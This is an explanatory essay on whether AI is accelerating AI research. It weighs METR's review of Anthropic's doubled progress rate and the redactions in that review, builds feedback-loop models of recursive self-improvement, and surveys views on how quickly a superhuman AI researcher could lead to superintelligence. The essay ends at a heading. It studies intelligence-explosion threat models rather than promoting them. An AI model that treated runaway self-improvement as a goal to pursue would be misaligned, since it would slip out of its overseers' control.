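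This would explain why METR found only 1.4 when it included all developers, and why OpenAI's recent data show so little acceleration. It also fits METR's view that something other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and training compute, which nostalgebraist didn't, and it still attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Future progress should help separate the two explanations, because after a one-off change in training methods it should settle at its new, faster rate. METR saw signs that some growth rates had continued to rise, which counts against a one-off change, though outsiders can't inspect those data.

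Part of the rise could also be a one-time jump. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, and a company then releases a much larger model that adds six points at once. The index gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times the normal rate, but gains 15 again the next year. In November 2026, *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong replotted METR's chart to test this. A jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised that ratio to 1.69. A jump alone didn't fit, as METR had also argued.

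On this reading, the acceleration is still real but somewhat smaller. dprkay tentatively guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The same comment lists other possible causes, including hiring. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a different explanation that had nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

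### What Anthropic kept from the public

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal where they depended on removed material.

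Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

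His concern about competitors is reasonable, but it leaves readers with a judgement they can't test. Zvi thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, and he may be right about METR's opinion. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can treat the conclusion as the opinion of well-informed outsiders. That opinion deserves considerable weight, but less than data that other people have tried to explain differently.

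Bot Mutiny reports that one METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

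Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access was useful. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this than before because its tests had begun to saturate. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

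METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. "Less than 2" and "about 2" can both describe 1.97, but they leave very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by Zvi.

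### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic said the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models to rate the work, and deciding who led a piece of work takes judgement, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Even a correct figure wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose the work in that 26% is also 26% of the critical path, and Claude does it instantly and helps with nothing else. By Amdahl's law, research would then be at most 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7 or more, Anthropic would need AI to help substantially with the work that people still lead. Its staff likewise told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from assistance and that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training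 on its own, though they saw signs that it might soon begin to.

Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to full automation by the end of that year. The result depends on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points passes 90% by February 2027. It would then approach 100% without reaching it, and the last few per cent might be the decisions that matter most.

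OpenAI's "automated research intern" doesn't come with a measure of how much faster the company's models improve. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards this goal, which it aims to reach by March 2028. That target is three months too late for the claim about 2027, although OpenAI could finish early and doesn't define this system in the same way as a SAR.

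## Work out whether the speed-up would sustain itself

METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before. This speed-up would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI added more than enough research to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress would then keep accelerating even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

A feedback loop can be strong without being that strong. Suppose each 1% improvement in a company's software lets AI do enough extra research to produce a further 0.5%. That 0.5% leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The chain adds up to 2%, so the software improves twice as fast as it would without the loop and then stays at that pace. If each 1% led to a further 0.9%, the total would be 10%. With s as the strength of the loop, the general rule is:

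speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s), for s below 1

At s = 1 or more, the total has no limit. A loop at half that critical strength (s = 0.5) would produce a lasting doubling of the pace. But a much stronger loop that started recently could also have doubled the pace so far, with most of its effect still to come, so we can't tell from the doubling alone which kind of loop Anthropic has.

### A model with one feedback loop

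Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A common version is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the level of the software, so doubling A halves the computing power the company needs to train an equally good model. The left side of the equation is how fast A rises. R is research input, meaning researchers and the computing power for their experiments.

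The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the input produces only 1.4 times as much progress, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls.

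Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. People usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Roughly, r is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

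With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 10 years |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about 1,000. At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after 31 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this mathematical extreme an intelligence explosion, but a real company would run into some other limit first.

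A loop with r below 1 can still produce very fast progress for a while, so showing that r is below 1 doesn't rule out a fast first year after automation. Suppose that automating research cuts the time for the first doubling to two months. Over the next year, the software doubles about four times at r = 0.7 and nearly 11 times at r = 1.2. One common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, which is about 1.6 doublings, so even at r = 0.7 the software would make more than two and a half years of progress in one year.

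### What the simple model leaves out

**People still do part of the work.** *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when AI has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can set its speed, whether that is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. By Amdahl's law, a project that still needs 5% of its original time can be at most 20 times as fast. That limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, so progress can accelerate while automation continues and then stop accelerating once AI has taken over everything it can. People who think the speed-up would sustain itself and people who don't would both expect some acceleration in 2026.

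**Experiments need chips.** Suppose a company multiplies the thinking that goes into its research but keeps the same chips for experiments. The table shows how much research output rises if the two inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in thinking | Thinking easily replaces experiments | In between | Thinking can barely replace experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
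| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | just under 2 |

Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution, and the columns use values of 2, 1 and 0.5. The formula for the last column is:

research = 1 ÷ (0.5/thinking + 0.5/experiments)

With 100 times the thinking and the same experiments, research output is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98 times the original. Even unlimited thinking could only double it. In the middle column, research rises with the square root of thinking, so a self-sustaining loop needs r above 2 instead of above 1. In the last column, the required r keeps rising as thinking increases. After a tenfold increase, r would have to exceed 11.

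Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and, writing with Cunningham and others, call the findings inconclusive. Experiments clearly use a lot of computing power. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to runs that didn't directly produce a public model. But that doesn't show how many of those runs a better researcher could have skipped.

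Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. This helps less if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company that couldn't expand its training runs might therefore gain much less from new algorithms. However, researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for and find ideas that work without larger runs.

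**Training takes time.** If a new model takes two months to train and put to work, the loop can run at most six times a year, however fast the research is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the length of this cycle as the eventual limit on the pace. Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training between July and October 2026, so the company doesn't seem to wait long between models. Better tools around an existing model can also help without retraining.

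**Some improvements have a limit.** If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves but falls no further until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls.

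A METR experiment from July 2026 found something like this on a small scale. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 per 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but more or less stopped finding them once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run on one heavily optimised task, so they are weak evidence about research that can change the goal or the method.

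### How well anyone knows r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that staff and chips for experiments do too:

r ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

That is exactly the boundary between a loop that accelerates and one that fades. Other published estimates of software progress fall on both sides of it. The last column is still based on the assumption that research input triples each year.

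| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate behind r = 1 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All of model development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All of model development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually work out how much models improved, subtract what extra computing power can explain, and credit algorithms with the rest. Errors in estimates of training compute therefore end up in r, and companies have rarely published their training compute since 2024. The effects of better training data also end up in r, and some researchers think they account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

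The result also depends on what counts as research input. This method counts both people and chips, which grew together in the past, so an r of 1 means that doubling both doubles the software. If AI multiplies the research labour but not the chips, the return is lower, as the table on experiments explains. Studies of human research also can't show whether AI researchers would work better or worse in parallel than people do.

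Earlier studies do agree that steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found it in software and AI algorithms. Better algorithms alone don't make the next ones easy enough to find, so a speed-up can sustain itself only if AI does more of the research.

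### The economists' rough calculation

Cunningham and colleagues went further than estimating r and calculated the strength of the whole loop. They multiplied three quantities:

loop strength = r × (research gained per point of capability) × (points gained from better software)

They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated from past models that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research output, which means about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would be met if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

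The actual figure seems to be lower, at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, which spread over the 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

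The 9% is probably too high as an average, since they think the engineers overstated their uplift and research also depends on things other than labour. But the return on the latest few points may be much higher than the average over all 16. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is just as uncertain. If r were 1.7 instead of 1, which is well within the range in the table, 9% a point would already be enough.

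In a note for METR, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's September version came out seven weeks before METR's investigation of Anthropic, and they don't appear to have published a new estimate since.

Self-reported uplift at Anthropic doubled in the few months between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model, which allows a rough update. At the threshold rate of 15% a point, productivity takes five points to double. Assuming the self-reports were accurate and all of the company's research sped up as much as its staff, the loop had reached the threshold if the newer model was at most five points ahead. If labour and experiments matter equally instead, the limit is two and a half points. The industry gains about 14 points a year, or nearly five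 in four months. Unless Anthropic was progressing more slowly than that, the self-reports suggest the loop was still below the threshold, or at most close to it.

### Naam's estimate and Lambert's frictions

Naam is more sceptical. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. In OpenAI's data from the first seven months of 2026, agents needed help with 14% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam also notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in its research, but completed none of them autonomously.

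The rule at the start of this section can be used to check Naam's range. A loop at a fifth of the critical strength would eventually speed up software progress by a factor of 1.25, and one at a tenth by only 1.1. That fits OpenAI's figures, which show a small acceleration, but not METR's estimates for Anthropic, which imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A loop would need at least 40% of the critical strength to sustain that. Naam published before METR did, and said he could be wrong because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. His range now looks too low for Anthropic, unless much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI has another cause or is temporary.

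In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects each round of improvement to lose some of its force. He therefore thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. A lower error doesn't necessarily make the model more useful, and leading researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after pretraining lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his PhD, and says it never changed his job.

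His second reason is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. The simple model represents these limits as a low λ. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make research only ten times as fast, and the loop sustains itself only if β is below 0.5. Lambert adds that people will continue to decide which projects get computing power worth billions of dollars, though he thinks this slows progress less.

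These frictions are real, but Lambert doesn't measure them. An AI that was good at managing research could assign the 400 tasks itself, although he expects AI managers to hit the same limit eventually. Anthropic's doubled pace is already hard to reconcile with his straight line, but it doesn't refute him, since he expects growth to look exponential before it flattens.

### The case for a stronger loop

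Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold acceleration is a much bigger effect than it sounds. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds only one, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, contributing three units, to raise the total from two to four.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the middle column of the table on experiments, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour (3²). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI must have multiplied labour by four to nine to double the pace. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. She thinks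 it is reasonable to expect the acceleration to compound as the models improve.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, since Cotra says substantially higher or lower values are plausible and METR considers the self-reports very weak evidence. Her argument also gives sceptics some support. If the uplift has to reach 10, up from somewhere between 4 and 9, just to keep progress at twice the old pace, growing difficulty is already offsetting much of what AI adds. A self-sustaining loop would have to raise the uplift faster than that.

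There is also evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about AI research with Claude's. The 2025 Claude models did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If AI can choose experiments well, a company needs fewer of them for each discovery, so a shortage of chips matters less.

METR found no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but this result is harder to interpret. Zvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report. METR also addressed a different question from the one economists ask, which is whether progress would accelerate with fixed chips and staff. Anthropic expects to have more chips, so the result doesn't show that the loop could continue without a growing supply. METR's question is still more useful for a forecast of 2027, because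 companies plan to keep buying chips.

Better AI models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can push the total above the threshold even when the research loop alone falls short. They expect the second loop to be slower because data centres take time to build.

Some critics think computing power explains more of the acceleration than AI does. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration, but companies also use compute to run research agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. A share can't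 exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and nothing like the same increase can happen again. If Anthropic made a similar shift, part of its speed-up came from a one-time reallocation.

### Which measurements would decide it

The amount of extra research the *latest* models make possible matters more than the average since 2025. A company could compare projects that use its new model with similar projects that use the previous one, and divide the gain by the difference in capability. A result well above 15% per point would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop if r is near 1. A result of 3% per point would support Naam's view.

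To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the loop. If it would add almost none, the last column of the table on experiments applies, and even a very large uplift in labour wouldn't help much.

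Better estimates of r need data on training compute since 2024 and on how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. The companies have these figures but have published few of them.

The claim that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive in 2027 depends only partly on the strength of the loop. At a steady two times the old pace, the 13 months from December 2026 to the end of 2027 contain 26 months of progress at the old rate. If a stronger loop doubled the pace again from July 2027, they would contain 38. That extra year of progress could bring a SAR forward into 2027 only if today's systems are between 26 and 38 months away at the old rate. If they are closer, the steady pace is enough, and if they are further away, even the stronger loop is too slow.

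## Trace the steps from automated research to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would be better than people at one kind of work. Many forecasters who expect one soon also expect superintelligence (ASI) shortly afterwards. Their reasoning goes back to I. J. Good's paper of 1965, which makes roughly this argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
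2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The fourth line doesn't follow from the third without further assumptions. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and if the gains shrink quickly enough with each new machine, the total improvement is limited.

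Good's machine also meets today's definition of ASI from the start, since it outperforms everyone at everything. Forecasters who start from a SAR therefore need to assume something Good didn't, that better AI research will produce AI that is also better at medicine, law and politics.

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, fills some of the gaps. It argues that AI will be as intelligent as people before long, and more intelligent than any person soon after that. Soon after that, it argues, AI will be as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each claim holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades and allows centuries for the whole sequence, so a reader can accept his whole argument and still reject a date of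 2028.

Chalmers also recognised that intelligence may not be a single quantity. His argument works for any ability that helps to build systems with more of it, and skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. But the other abilities that people care about must then improve along with it.

Three of the premises are empirical:

- AI becomes better than people at designing AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch AI's answer from early evidence is no.
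- Gains in AI research carry over to general ability.
- No limit stops progress before AI is far beyond people. Even if the research loop can sustain itself, AI could run out of useful data or reach a ceiling in some fields.

### What has to happen after AI takes over AI research

The claim "then superintelligence follows" combines several separate developments. Automated AI researchers have to find better training methods, and those methods have to produce expert ability in other fields. AI then has to far surpass the experts in those fields. If the forecast is about a changed world, people or machines also have to put that ability to use.

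The evidence is strongest for better training methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) attributes the better data mainly to improvements in how researchers filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so a SAR presumably could too.

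Patel also makes a good argument that research gains spread to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other tasks.

One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a score that AI can't cheat. Patel replies that some scores already measure general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggests asking whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

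These would be good tests of learning, but an AI could do well on them and still be bad at many jobs. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so the gains did spread, but very unevenly. For example, Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, but that AI is still "remarkably bad" at writing. To improve at work that no program can score, AI probably needs records of how skilled people do it and a lot of feedback from people who can judge the result.

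Going far beyond experts is harder still, because expert feedback mainly teaches an AI to produce what experts approve of. To surpass them, it needs another way to tell that an answer is better than theirs, which in most sciences means experiments. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that sells AI, told the IMF in October that AI was starting to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously", and in *Import AI 477* (2026) he calls this the early stages of the singularity. The best evidence for his claim is in mathematics.

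Effects in the world take even longer, because new technology requires experiments and new industry requires mines, factories and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats progress in AI, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" as separate developments.

Disputes about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often mix these up. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that the terms are unclear, and mentions an older definition by Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual pace, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary. A company could also go from a SAR to an ASI in months while the economy hardly changed.

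### The case for a fast passage

Christiano helped invent the method that companies used to turn language models into chatbots, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three lectures in Toronto and an interview in November 2026, he argued that superintelligence could arrive quickly. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance that AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything" will exist within a year if companies don't slow down. That is alarming, but it also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year.

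One of his reasons is that, he argues, AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning messier and more limited by computing power than mathematics, but that companies are also investing far more in automating it. His other reason is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) adds that he thinks automation will rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour, and that ten years of AI progress could happen in one.

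That would require a pace five times faster than METR's estimate for October. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast AI could reach that pace only if no more than a tenth of the critical path still ran at the old speed. This is possible once AI does all the research, but waiting for training runs could easily take up more than a tenth of the path.

Automated researchers would have advantages that no human team has. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each working 20 times as fast as a person. In a month they would do as much work as one person could in almost 17,000 years, although much of it would overlap. When one copy learns something useful, the company can train the others on it. If the model is bad at contract law, the copies can collect cases, write exercises and train a successor that is better at it. People who expect a fast transition to superintelligence therefore see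 a missing skill as a problem that the automated researchers can solve.

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI has replaced all human AI researchers and that the supply of chips stays fixed. The result depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to research, and how far software is from its physical limits. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They had to guess many of the inputs, but this is the most useful published estimate because anyone can change the guesses and see how the result changes. Christiano's ten years of progress in one year is therefore possible in their model but not what they expect, though a growing supply of chips would make it more likely.

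Nobody knows how many years of progress separate a SAR from an ASI. GPT-6 Astra came a little more than three years after GPT-4. Another jump of that size would be enormous, but the resulting AI might still be unable to run a hospital.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in 2026 he thought it was most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he describes superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls that TED-AI and places it one milestone below artificial superintelligence (ASI).

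### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that inventing an AI method is much quicker than making dependable products from it, and that people and organisations need even longer to adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy over decades.

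In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that AI agents do better where errors do little harm. He finds OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops for him, because a bad purchase would cost him money, while a bad paragraph only wastes a reader's time. The harm from errors also limits how AI can learn, since nobody will let it practise surgery by trial and error.

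Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. They say in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an AI has to keep learning from experience. If they are right, an AI trained only in a data centre would do badly at many jobs until it had spent time doing them. They have founded a company to build AI that learns continuously, so they have an interest in this being true.

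An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The economist Tyler Cowen says in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World Talk* that he expects people to spend a very long time rebuilding all their institutions around AI, but a superintelligence could exist before that work had properly begun. Christiano also argues that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, so it wouldn't need to know every job in advance.

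Physical skill may also be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, first by imitating people on a large scale and then by practising in simulation. He thinks researchers still have to get skills practised in simulation to work in the real world.

But a brilliant learner still has to wait for results. It can learn more from each surgical operation than a person would, but it can't find out today whether a patient will be healthy in five years. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that every task leaves much room to outperform the best people. For example, they don't expect AI to predict world politics much better than trained human forecasters, because so much of politics depends on chance.

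The normal-technology view is therefore most convincing about how quickly the world will change, and much less convincing about mathematics and programming, where AI can practise easily and has improved very quickly. AI research is similar enough to these fields that AI could plausibly become much better at it quickly. There is still little evidence that AI would become superhuman in nearly every field, as ASI requires, equally quickly.

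### Drug development as an example

Suppose an AI is as good as the best chemists and doctors and can think almost instantly. The current times below are rough but realistic for a drug against a chronic disease, and the shorter times are guesses.

| Stage | Now | With near-instant thought | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4 years | 1 year | Making molecules and testing them in a laboratory |
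| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.5 years | 1 year | Waiting for harm to appear |
| Small human trials for safety and dose | 1.5 years | 1 year | Raising doses carefully |
| Medium-sized trials | 2.5 years | 2 years | Recruiting and following patients |
| Large trials | 3 years | 2.5 years | Seeing whether patients stay healthier |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 6 months | Checking the evidence and deciding |
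| **Total** | **13.5 years** | **8 years** | |

Development becomes only 1.7 times as fast, and more than half of the saving comes from the first stage. But better thinking also helps in ways that aren't counted in the total time. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually reaches patients. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines.

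Some of the remaining delay is also a choice. Covid-19 vaccines went from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in less than a year, because companies overlapped the stages and governments paid for factories in advance. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the groups. A drug meant to slow dementia over five years can't be tested that quickly. A blood test that predicted the outcome would help, but researchers would first need long studies to show that its predictions were right.

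This delay slows how fast AI learns, as well as how soon patients benefit. An AI could design thousands of drugs in a day, but it would have to wait years to learn which ones worked, whereas it could check a proof quickly. Even if it were already far better than human drug designers, nobody could confirm that until the trials ended.

### Why an ASI date is less certain than a SAR date

An ASI forecast includes the uncertainty about when a SAR will arrive, plus the uncertainty about what happens next. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a SAR will arrive between the start of 2028 and the end of 2031, and that ASI will follow between six months and ten years later. ASI could then arrive at any time from mid-2028 to the end of 2041. The range is four years for the SAR but more than 13 years for ASI.

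The two delays also tend to be long or short together. If a shortage of chips holds up the SAR, it will probably slow later research too. A forecaster who treats the delays as unrelated will therefore underestimate the chance of both very early and very late dates. The definition of ASI also matters, because if human experts are already near the ceiling in enough fields, even extremely powerful AI might never meet it.

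Forecasters also have much less to measure here. They can extend a trend in research tasks towards a SAR, but nobody has seen an AI go from expert ability to far beyond it across most kinds of work. Christiano says of his estimates of an AI takeover, which partly depends on how soon ASI arrives, that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events can supply the number, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview that predates most of the autumn's evidence, Ord argues for broad timelines partly because self-improvement "might not even work".

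The economist Ege Erdil's forecast shows how broad such a timeline can be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

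## Take a dated forecast apart: Bio Anchors and AI 2027

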